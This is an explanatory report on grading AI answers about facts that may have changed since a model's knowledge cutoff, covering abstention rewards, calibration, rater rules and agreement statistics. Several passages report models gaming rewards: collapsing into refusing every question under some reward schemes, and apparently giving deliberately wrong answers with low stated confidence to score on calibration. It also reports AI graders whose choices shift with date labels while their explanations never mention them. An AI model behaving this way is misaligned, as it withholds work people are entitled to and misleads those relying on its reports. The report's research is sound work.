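| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
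| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Graders did worse with an incomplete record than with none, because they relied on it over the texts in front of them. When the record's wording changed from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, graders still missed most of the outdated standards they had caught without it. A warning helped three graders catch most of these again, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that had been updated but not replaced.

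The graders did take account of the question date. When the question was about a time before the replacement, the old standard was the right answer. Given only the texts, three graders accepted it every time and Claude accepted it 45 times out of 48. In an earlier pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B rejected almost every old citation, whatever the date. Both texts were always available, so these tests don't show what happens when a grader has to rely on its memory. In the minister's case, though, they are a reason to give the grader an entry such as "Birch replaced Alder on 10 April 2026", along with the date when someone last checked the record.

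Date labels can also influence a grader when they should be irrelevant. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave AI graders pairs of answers to general-knowledge questions and labeled one as written "recently (in 2025)" and the other "a long time ago (in 1950)". GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when that answer had the recent label and 42 percent when the labels were swapped, and its explanations never mentioned the dates.

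*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six graders and found the same preference for recent labels. On the general-knowledge questions, only Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B often mentioned the dates in their explanations, and their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. A developer who reads a grader's explanations would therefore miss most of the effect. However, the labels were 75 years apart, and an answer from 1950 might deserve some suspicion on a scientific question. Neither study tested labels only a few months apart, which is the usual gap between a model's cutoff and the question date.

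## What does each way of grading teach the model?

Grades used for training, unlike those used only for evaluation, change the model. When the developer adjusts its parameters to favour "Alder is the minister", this also affects its answers about prices, laws and other ministers, because the same parameters produce every answer. The model therefore tends towards whatever habit scores highest on average, whether or not the rubric's writers intended it.

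Many recent experiments use a training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to one question, and a grader scores each. The method then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Only differences within the group count, so if every answer gets the same grade, the model learns nothing from that question.

### Correct answers that teach guessing

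John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that training on correct answers can teach a model to make things up. His example, as The Decoder reported it, was a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. Suppose people write good answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. If the title *Solo* was in the pretraining text, the model learns to report information it has, but if it wasn't, the model learns to produce a title without having that information. The people who write the answers usually can't tell which case applies.

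Gao (2021) had similarly argued, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, that a model that imitates someone with more information learns to guess the missing information and then act as confidently as if it had seen it. For example, a rater who writes "Birch is the minister" in June has read the news from April, which a model with a January cutoff has not seen.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and concluded that questions of knowledge require reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes its own answers and receives scores for them. Invented answers usually score badly, so the model scores better by relying on what it knows or declining to answer. But this works only if declining scores better than a wrong answer.

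One commenter on Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, models trained by imitation alone made things up less than models trained further on human ratings. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. A third doubted that Goldberg's argument applies when training adjusts all of a model's parameters, since the model might then simply learn the new fact.

### An experiment with new facts

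In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on Google's PaLM 2-S with short factual questions, such as who founded Science of Mind. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and took its top answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right.

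They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, trained the model to imitate the answers, and tested it on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference to its test results. After 50 passes it had memorised the whole training set, and the unknown facts clearly hurt its test results.

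A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

If half the training facts are unknown to the model, learning the known half raises accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points and learning the unknown half lowers it by about 4.2. The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown. On facts the model had known reliably before training, accuracy fell from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that the training set didn't include. This partly answers the third commenter, because the model did learn the new facts but got worse at recalling old ones.

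The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The table compares the results after 50 passes through each version of a training set in which half the facts were unknown. The figures are shares of all test questions.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34% | 21% | 44% |

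The model lost about four points of right answers and avoided 40 points of wrong ones.

The study covers one model and short answers, and its unknown facts were mostly obscure, not recent. In the transport minister example, the model's firm memory of Alder competes with the new name, so the effect could be larger or smaller. To support the general finding, Gekhman and colleagues cite a multiple-choice study by Ren and colleagues with similar results. They also cite evidence that models answer unfamiliar questions in the style their training used for unfamiliar ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also reports that a newly learned answer becomes more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model taught "Birch" might give that name for another country's minister.

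### A penalty for wrong answers

If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model never gains by admitting ignorance, because even a poor guess has some chance of scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten well-known benchmarks used this kind of right-or-wrong grading. They proposed choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and scoring answers as follows:

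- 1 for a correct answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer

If p is the chance that the answer is right, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1, and with 0.9 it is 9. (For 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

The minister in the earlier example holds an office that changes hands every four years on average. Three months after the cutoff, the chance that "Alder" is still right is 0.94. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering scores 0.94 − 0.06 × 9 = 0.40 on average, and the model should answer. After 18 months, the chance is 0.69 and the average score is −2.1, so it should decline. Under right-or-wrong grading, it should name Alder in both cases, and even 20 years after the cutoff.

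Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold because the model otherwise has no indication of how cautious to be. They also point out that search doesn't remove the problem, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing reliable. They acknowledge that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" don't cover every answer. A warning that information may be out of date, for instance, fits none of the three.

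### Plain answer, flag, search or silence

Invented scores can illustrate what happens when flagged answers get their own grade. This time, p is the chance that the remembered fact still holds, which a rater can estimate from how often such facts change.

| Answer | Fact still holds | Fact has changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "Alder is the minister." | +1 | −1 | 2p − 1 |
| Flagged: "Alder held the post in January, but that may have changed." | +0.8 | −0.2 | p − 0.2 |
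| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Silence is best when p is below 0.2, a flagged answer is best between 0.2 and 0.8, and a plain answer is best above 0.8, where its score of 2p − 1 is greater than the flagged answer's p − 0.2. If the rate of change is constant, these thresholds correspond to the following ages of the model's knowledge.

| Fact | Plain answer is best | Flag is best | Silence is best |
|---|---|---|---|
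| An office that changes hands every four years | Up to 11 months | 11 months to 6.4 years | After 6.4 years |
| A price that changes twice a year | Up to 6 weeks | 6 weeks to 10 months | After 10 months |

Now suppose the assistant can search, the search leads to the right answer 95 percent of the time, and the delay lowers the score by 0.1. If a failed search leads to a plain wrong answer, the average score is 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.8. That is better than a plain answer from memory when p is below 0.9, which happens from about five months after the cutoff in the minister example. A flagged answer from memory would score 0.8 only if the fact were certain to hold, so with these scores, an assistant that can search should never give one.

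A single set of scores for all questions would teach the model the wrong habit for some of them, because mistakes matter more in some settings than in others. Three months after the cutoff, the plain answer averages 0.88 and the flagged one 0.74, so this grading teaches the model to leave out the flag. That suits a casual quiz but not a formal letter. If an unflagged wrong answer loses 5 points instead of 1, the plain answer averages 0.64 and the flag wins whenever p is below 0.96. Unless the assistant notices when a search fails and says so, search drops to 0.6, because its rare failures now lose more points too.

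### What happens when the scores are wrong

**Confident stale answers.** If raters ignore flags, the flagged answer gets the same +1 or −1 as the plain one. Both then average 2p − 1, so the flag doesn't change the average score. If raters also like confident answers slightly better, the plain answer has the higher average at every value of p. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Reward models, which developers train to predict raters' choices, inherit this preference.

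**Disclaimers on everything.** Suppose raters give a correct flagged answer the full +1 instead of 0.8. A flagged answer then scores, on average, 0.8 × (1 − p) more than a plain one. That difference is never negative, so the model loses nothing by flagging even a settled fact like the boiling point of water. The small deduction for an unneeded flag prevents this.

If raters don't count the delay, they teach the model to search needlessly. In the example, searching then averages 0.9, which is better than answering from memory whenever p is below 0.95. The model would look up a minister three months after the cutoff, even for a quiz. If searches also never failed, an answer from memory could never score higher than a search, even for a settled fact.

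**Scattered new facts.** If Alder is still in office, the plain answer scores best, and if Birch has taken over, giving no answer does. The flagged answer comes second in both cases but scores best on average over many questions that look alike to the model. Repeated training on the same questions can remove that advantage, because the model can learn which officeholders to name plainly and which to avoid naming.

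A lucky guess has a similar effect. If an answer names Birch, who was deputy minister, and a rater gives it +1, training makes the model more likely to name Birch. The model then has only a few facts from the months when raters were working, all about countries they happened to ask about. It may also give January as the end of its information when some of it is more recent. Raters can avoid this by grading the model's conduct without considering whether its guess was right.

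### Experiments that reward "I don't know"

None of these experiments used the four-way scoring above. The closest ones rewarded models for declining to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards, one that gave −1 to every response that wasn't correct and another that gave 0 for admitting uncertainty. The second corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents, on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

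| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1 if correct, 0 if uncertain, −1 if wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated "I don't know", as the theory predicts. GRPO compares the answers within a group. When a group contained only wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty, all of them got −1, so the model learned nothing from that group. When the group also contained a correct answer, training made the admissions less likely. The other reward scored an admission above a wrong answer, which halved the errors but also lowered the share of correct answers by about four points.

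The same reward can also teach a model to refuse every question. *KARL* (2026) reports that scoring correct answers +1, refusals 0 and wrong answers −1 can drive a model into an "abstention trap" early in training. At that stage, many groups of answers contain errors and refusals but nothing correct, and each of these groups makes refusing more likely. Once the model refuses every time, all the answers in a group get the same score and learning stops. The risk may depend on how often the model is right at the start.

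Models also differ in how they respond to the size of the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B declined 41 percent of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent. The same reward made Granite-3.3-2B decline every question. On open-ended questions, the method failed because the untrained model said "I don't know" so rarely that training had almost nothing to reinforce. Goldberg had predicted this problem in 2023 and suggested teaching the phrase by imitation first.

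In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) looked for the point at which a model stops trying. In one test, a small model received a reward of b for saying "I don't know" to a maths problem and r for a correct answer. It was correct 70 percent of the time when it tried, so trying earned a higher reward on average when 0.7 × r was greater than b. They ran similar comparisons in six other settings, including two where a model had to find bugs in programs. They defined collapse as trying on at most 20 percent of problems. In all seven settings, no run ended in collapse when trying earned a higher reward on average.

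Some runs survived slightly below that threshold because the model's attempts improved with practice. A control experiment on logic problems rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. Every control run below the threshold collapsed. Facts from after the cutoff are probably more like the control, since practice can't help a model recall a minister it has never read about. If so, it would be hard to recover from setting the reward for not answering too high.

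One remedy is to vary the reward for declining by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search, and sets this reward at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. Answering is then better rewarded than declining when that chance is above a half. The method also lowers the reward for declining if the model declines too often and raises it if the model declines too rarely. For facts that may be out of date, a developer could set the reward in the same way, using the chance that the fact still holds.

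### Rewards for stated confidence and other ways of being honest

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, but some versions of this reward can favor deliberately wrong answers, because a model that gives one and reports almost no confidence in it has stated its confidence accurately. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found signs of this in Qwen 3 4B and a small Gemma 4 model. As their accuracy fell, they declined to answer more often, apparently as a way of being wrong on purpose. The effect did not appear with a logarithmic reward that gave no advantage to deliberate errors at any confidence level the models could state.

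Rewarding flags has the same weakness. A rubric that gives full marks for any dated warning would give the same score to a warning that names Cole and one that names Alder, so the grader has to check the dated claim as well as the warning.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model that refuses to guess to also name the missing information or ask a useful question, which is closer to a good staleness flag than a refusal alone. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward based on a check against retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell by 44.4 percent on one set of short questions and 21.7 percent on another, without making the model worse at maths, programming or following instructions. For changing facts, such a check is only as current as the documents, so if they date from January, it rewards the answer "Alder".

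### Does the habit carry over to other questions?

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage of text and trained them on questions about dated facts, such as whom the actress Anna Karina was married to from 1966 to 1967. Some of the questions had no answer. A correct "No Answer" earned 1, a correct name earned up to 2, and any mistake earned 0. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 43.4 percent of the easier questions exactly right, compared with 40.0 percent for GPT-4o.

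When 12.4 percent of the questions were unanswerable, the model mostly ignored the option to decline. When the researchers raised the share to 50 percent, it declined everything. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a model that always answers gets 40 percent of the answerable questions right and earns no partial credit. With 12.4 percent unanswerable, it earns 0.70 per question, while always declining earns 0.12. With 50 percent, it earns 0.40, while always declining earns 0.50. Training mostly on questions about facts that have changed could likewise teach a model to stop naming officeholders at all.

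The habit also transferred poorly. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions that doesn't focus on dates, the untrained model correctly declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions but wrongly declined 1,047 answerable ones. After training on the easier dated questions, it correctly declined 11 and wrongly declined 4. So a developer who trains a model to flag possibly outdated answers about ministers shouldn't assume that it will do the same for prices or legal deadlines. But these tests gave the model a passage to read, so they don't measure how it handles its own outdated memory.

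### Training a model to use its latest knowledge

A model sometimes gives an outdated answer even though it has learned the newer fact, and in those cases it doesn't need to flag the answer as possibly outdated or decline to answer. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 70B had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts as of 2019.

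The researchers tried three ways of getting the model to answer as of 2022. They scored its answers by word overlap with the correct answers for that year, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | Overlap with 2022 answers |
|---|---|
| No change | 17.2 |
| Adding the year and dated examples to the prompt | 27.4 |
| Training on 2022 answers | 27.9 |
| Training on the latest answer the model knows | 25.7 |

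Training on 2022 answers raised the score by 62 percent, although the training questions mentioned no date. The gain was no larger for test questions that resembled the training ones, which suggests that the model was using information it had already learned. Training only on questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly worked slightly better than training on all of them, which is consistent with Schulman's argument.

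The last method in the table matters most for staleness flags, even though its score for 2022 is lower. For each question, the researchers found the most recent year whose answer the model could produce. They then trained the model to write "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", that year, and then the answer, so each fact has its own date. This version was also the most likely to give an answer that had been right in some year since 2000.

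One of their measures gives partial credit for old answers by multiplying the score by 0.8 for each year the answer is out of date, so an answer three years out of date gets about half. Used as a grade, it would score Alder above Cole, while right-or-wrong grading on 1 May gives both zero. But it would also give some credit for an unflagged stale answer, so it works better for measuring recall than for grading conduct.

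Even the best score was low, and Llama 2 is now very old. This training also can't supply facts from after the cutoff, so it can change a model's answer from Cole to Alder but not to Birch.

### Graded data goes out of date too

Months pass between a rater's grade and a user's question, and developers may reuse graded answers to train later models. Suppose a rater approved "Alder" in February 2026, and the developer uses that grade to train a new model with a June cutoff. The new model has read about Birch, but the old grade teaches it to say "Alder". Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a dataset released in 2019. The model's answers then best matched the facts as of 2017, probably because much of the dataset's information came from around that time.

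If a new model is trained on an old model's answers, a correct flag such as "my information runs to January 2026" teaches the new model the wrong cutoff. This may be one reason some models give cutoffs that are too early, though nobody has shown this. Developers can avoid the problem by removing such dates from old data or replacing them with the new model's cutoff.

The gap between the cutoff and the question grows as well. If raters grade answers three months after the cutoff, when 94 percent of the ministers are still in office, plain answers earn the most under the example's scores. Users may still be asking the same model 18 months after the cutoff, when only 69 percent are still in office and a flag would be better. Training that includes only dates soon after the cutoff doesn't teach the model to add the flag as the gap grows.

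Developers could include future dates in the training prompts. If a prompt written in June 2026 is dated July 2027 and asks who the transport minister is, a rater can't grade the answer for truth because nobody knows yet. The rater can still grade how the model handles the question, since that doesn't depend on who holds the office.

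## How can this be written as a rule that raters can check?

"Be accurate about things that change" is a reasonable aim but too vague for raters to apply consistently. A checkable rule has to describe things a rater can observe, such as whether the assistant searched and whether its answer includes a date.

### A draft rule

This draft is only an illustration. It combines instructions that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, but neither company uses this text.

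If an answer depends on a fact that may have changed since the assistant's knowledge cutoff, and a mistake would matter to the user, the assistant should search if it can and give the date of the source. If it can't search, it should give its latest information, the date when that information was true and a place to check it. If a mistake could also cause serious harm and the user can easily reach a reliable source, the assistant should refer the user to that source instead of answering from memory. The assistant should not guess at changes it has no information about, deny an event that would have happened after its cutoff only because it has no record of it, or add a warning to a settled fact.

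Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant that lacks confidence should use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. OpenAI doesn't say which to try first, so the draft sets an order. The instructions to give the latest information and not to deny events after the cutoff come from Anthropic's paragraph on knowledge cutoffs. The referral extends Anthropic's rule on children's medicines to other facts that could cause serious harm.

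The last instruction, on needless warnings, has a precedent in one of OpenAI's examples. A user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", which is widespread on the web. The correct hash alone is compliant, but adding "If I remember correctly" before it lowers the grade to "minor issues", which is between compliant and violation. The draft gives needless warnings the same grade.

### The rater's information sheet

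Raters can't apply this rule with only the question and the answer. The table lists what else they need, using the earlier example of a user who wants the minister's name for a formal letter.

| Information | Example | What the rater uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, with any developer instructions | The user is writing a formal letter | Estimating the harm of a mistake, and checking that the developer allowed warnings |
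| Question date | 1 May 2026 | Working out how old the model's knowledge was |
| Date in the model's prompt | 1 May 2026 | Checking that the model could work this out too |
| Knowledge cutoff | 31 January 2026 | Separating stale answers from failures of recall |
| Browsing | Off (if on, a transcript of all searches) | Deciding whether the model could have found the new fact |
| Reference answer at the cutoff, with source | Alder, from a copy of the ministry's website saved on 30 January | Checking what the model should have known |
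| Reference answer on the question date, with source and date of last check | Birch, from the ministry's announcement of 10 April, last checked on 1 June | Grading truth |

The rater should see the last row only after grading the assistant's conduct, because knowing the outcome distorts that grade.

Some evidence suggests that missing information causes raters to disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by physicians who had graded AI answers to health questions against written criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases overall. Other physicians had recorded the kind of uncertainty present in a subset of the questions. Disagreement was 28.0 percent where the question was ambiguous or lacked necessary context, 13.4 percent where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2 percent where there was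 no uncertainty.

That comparison concerns gaps in what the user wrote, which an information sheet can't fill. These categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. But a rater who doesn't know whether the assistant could search also lacks context, so the sheet should remove at least one source of disagreement.

### The rater's steps

1. **Is the fact time-sensitive?** Consider every claim in the answer, including details the user didn't ask for. If all of them are settled, check only for errors and needless warnings.
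2. **Was the answer true at the cutoff?** If not, record a recall error.
3. **Could the model have searched?** If it did, compare the answer with what it found.
4. **Does the answer have a date or a flag?** Copy the words that give the date, the reason for doubt and the place to check.
5. **Are the stakes high enough to require a search or silence?** Estimate the harm if the user relied on an outdated answer. Then record the conduct grade, which is final.
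6. **Was the answer true on the question date?** Look at the last row of the sheet and record the truth grade.

Raters grade conduct as pass, minor issue or fail, and truth as true, false or open. "Open" is for an answer that is accurate for the date it gives but doesn't settle what is true on the question date. An example is "Alder held the post in January, but that may have changed."

Whether to combine the conduct and truth grades depends on their purpose. In training, an answer that fails on conduct ranks below one that passes, even if the failing answer happens to be true. If two answers have the same conduct grade, the true one ranks higher, but only when the model could have known the fact from its training text or a search. A company deciding whether to release a product should report the two grades side by side, because an average could hide that a well-behaved model's knowledge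 is years out of date.

### Eight answers and their grades

The cases below use the dates and ministers on the information sheet. The user is writing the formal letter in every case except the one about boiling water. Search is off unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Case | Answer | Truth | Conduct | Reason for the conduct grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale and plain | "Alder is the minister." | False | Fail | A mistake would waste half an hour, and nothing tells the user to check |
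| Stale and dated | "Alder held the post in January, but that may have changed. The ministry's website lists the current minister." | Open | Pass | The user gets the latest information the model has, its date and a place to check |
| Stale with a general disclaimer | "Alder is the minister. AI can make mistakes." | False | Fail | The disclaimer would fit any answer and doesn't mention that the name may be old |
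| Stale although search was available | The same dated answer, with search on and unused | Open | Fail | The ministry's website had named Birch for three weeks |
| Right by a lucky guess | "Birch is the minister." | True | Fail | The model had no information about a change |
| Wrong even at the cutoff | "Cole held the post in January, but that may have changed." | False | Fail | Alder had been minister since 2024, so this is a recall error |
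| Settled fact with a needless flag | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level, as of January 2026, but this may have changed." | True | Minor issue | The warning gives a false reason for doubt |
| True later event denied | The user mentions that Birch replaced Alder in April. "That's incorrect. Alder is still the minister." | False | Fail | The model's information ends in January, so it can't rule out a change in April |

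A rater who didn't know whether search was on would have to give both copies of the dated answer the same grade.

Some of the other verdicts would change if the stakes were different. "Alder is the minister" would get a pass for conduct in a casual quiz. If the question was about a child's medicine, an answer from memory would fail even if it gave the date of its information.

The answer "Alder is the minister, but I may be out of date" falls between two of the cases. Unlike the general disclaimer, it gives a relevant reason for doubt, but it includes no date and no place to check. Raters would mark it as having a minor issue under the draft rule.

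Three conduct grades may be too few for training, since six of the eight answers fail. A developer could rank the denial below the plain stale answer, because the denial may also persuade the user that correct news is wrong.

### Would raters agree?

No published study appears to have measured how well raters agree when they grade stale answers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the paper on DeepMind's Sparrow, tested whether specific rules improve agreement about harm. The study used 1,078 conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot break a rule. Other raters then judged each conversation against a general rule not to make harmful statements and against specific rules such as not making threats, with two raters for each rule.

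The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.37 for the general rule and 0.53 for whether a conversation had broken any of the specific rules. The 95 percent intervals (0.29 to 0.46 and 0.47 to 0.59) don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real. But 0.53 is only moderate, and the researchers had dropped all the "unsure" ratings. Rating stale answers also requires looking things up, which rating threats doesn't.

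Agreement on facts isn't much higher. In *Autorubric* (2026), two sets of labels for the same 50 items had a kappa of 0.62 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.87 for how natural the text sounded. The disagreements were typically about whether an omission counted as a factual gap. "Alder held the post in January" raises the same problem because it leaves out who is minister now. The "open" grade is meant to keep raters from disagreeing about it.

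Agreement was higher (kappa 0.84) in *Look It Up* (2025), where people selected questions about changeable facts. The criteria listed roles, offices, leadership positions and other attributes with a strong possibility of changing. This favours naming kinds of fact in the rule, but the tasks differ too much to tell whether the criteria caused the higher agreement.

Who writes the rubric also seems to matter. In a test reported in *RubricBench* (2026), two people tried to pick the better answer in each of 100 pairs. They were right 92 percent of the time with rubrics written by people and 61 percent of the time with rubrics from Google's Gemini. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

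Examples can help at least some AI graders agree with people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human scores for student essays and for how well answers followed instructions. Overall, examples and added context increased agreement, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it. When graders scored the ideas in one set of essays, such additions raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.47 to 0.55 but left Llama 3.1 70B's unchanged at 0.55. A developer could therefore include the eight cases as examples but should avoid adding a clause for every exception.

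### What remains hard to check

**Blurred cutoffs.** A strict rater would record a recall error even if the fact changed only days before the cutoff. To avoid this, the rater could mark the recall question "unclear" and not count it against the answer if the fact changed in the three months before the stated cutoff.

Three months would be enough for several of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested, but not for GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores dropped ten months early. For a model like that, the developer should test it on the subject and put the measured date on the sheet.

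Published labelling guides define "time-sensitive" differently. *KNVQA* (2023) counts an answer as time-sensitive if it changes over decades, and gives the record for most goals in the World Cup as an example. A record that had stood for 25 years would be time-sensitive under *KNVQA*, but could be settled under the 20-to-30-year rule of thumb that Pletenev and colleagues used.

Raters may not realise that the line is unclear to them. The students who labelled questions for Piryani and colleagues rated the task's difficulty at only 2.26 out of 5 on average, but their majority label differed from the dataset's for about a quarter of the questions. A developer could give raters a list of common kinds of fact, such as offices, prices, laws and safety limits, with an estimate of how often each changes. Raters would then weigh that estimate against the stakes, as in the earlier test for when a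 warning is worth including.

Raters should also have the answer in front of them when they judge whether it is time-sensitive. In the Sparrow study, raters read a conversation and judged whether the next reply would need evidence from a search. In 7 percent of cases, they thought it would but Sparrow replied without any evidence. After seeing the reply, they changed their minds in 51 percent of those cases.

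Raters may disagree about whether a date is good enough. In *SCORE* (2026), people and AI graders checked answers for details about a hazard. They agreed on the hazard itself in 88 percent of cases, but on the timeline in only 40 to 45 percent. The rater therefore has to copy the words that give the date, so that someone else can check the judgment more easily.

Raters can save time by sharing records of who held each office. Suppose it takes five minutes to find out who held an office on two dates. Doing this separately for 1,000 answers would take 83 hours. If the answers concern only 50 offices, making one shared record for each would take about four hours in total. The records need only occasional rechecking. If an office changes hands every four years, its record has about a 2 percent chance of being outdated a month after the last check.

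An AI model can do some of the sorting. In human checks, the model that Jiang and colleagues used to find time-sensitive questions missed none and was 90 percent accurate. At the next stage, people still disagreed about whether answers from an automated search matched the evidence it had found, with a kappa of only 0.6. If lookups remain too expensive, the developer could grade conduct for every answer and truth for a random sample. A full conduct grade still needs the reference answer at the cutoff, but that answer doesn't change, so each question needs only one lookup for as long as the model is in use.

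### A pilot

A pilot should test the rule separately from the information sheet. Raters could be randomly divided into three groups:

- one with only the instruction to be accurate about things that change;
- one with the draft rule and the eight cases;
- one with the rule, the cases and the information sheet.

If two raters in each group grade the same 200 answers, that makes 1,200 gradings, which take 60 hours at three minutes each. If a group's raters agree on 80 percent of answers, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. A difference of less than about 8 points between groups could be due to chance.

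The sample should contain roughly equal numbers of answers that should pass and answers that should fail, because kappa can be misleading when one verdict dominates. Suppose two raters agree on 94 of 100 answers. If each passes 50 of them, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.88. If each passes 95, they would agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance, and kappa is only 0.37, although the raters agreed just as often.

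*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls kappa unstable for this reason and also reports the plain percentage of agreement. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) adds Randolph's kappa, which doesn't depend on how often raters choose each verdict and would be 0.88 in both examples. The pilot should report the plain percentage and at least one of these statistics for every step, since raters might agree about dates but not about stakes.

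Agreement alone doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the clauses in several rubrics that caused the most disagreement among five AI graders, and had an AI model rewrite them. On news summaries, the graders' agreement with each other (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. A few experts should therefore settle the verdicts for some of the pilot's answers in advance and give their reasons, so that the developer can see whether a group of raters is agreeing on the wrong grade.

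AI graders should take the same test, which would cost little. Han and Kim's main experiment cost $237 for 129,770 gradings, or about a fifth of a cent each.

When a grader's verdict differs from the experts', someone has to find out why. Guo and Wolfe sort these disagreements into errors in the rubric, in the grader's reading of it and in the human label. The rule needs rewriting only if the error is in the rubric.

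Each rater should also regrade about 20 of the answers some weeks later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same atypical breast biopsies twice agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. If raters contradict themselves that often, clearer wording is unlikely to fix the problem, and the developer should instead average several raters' grades.
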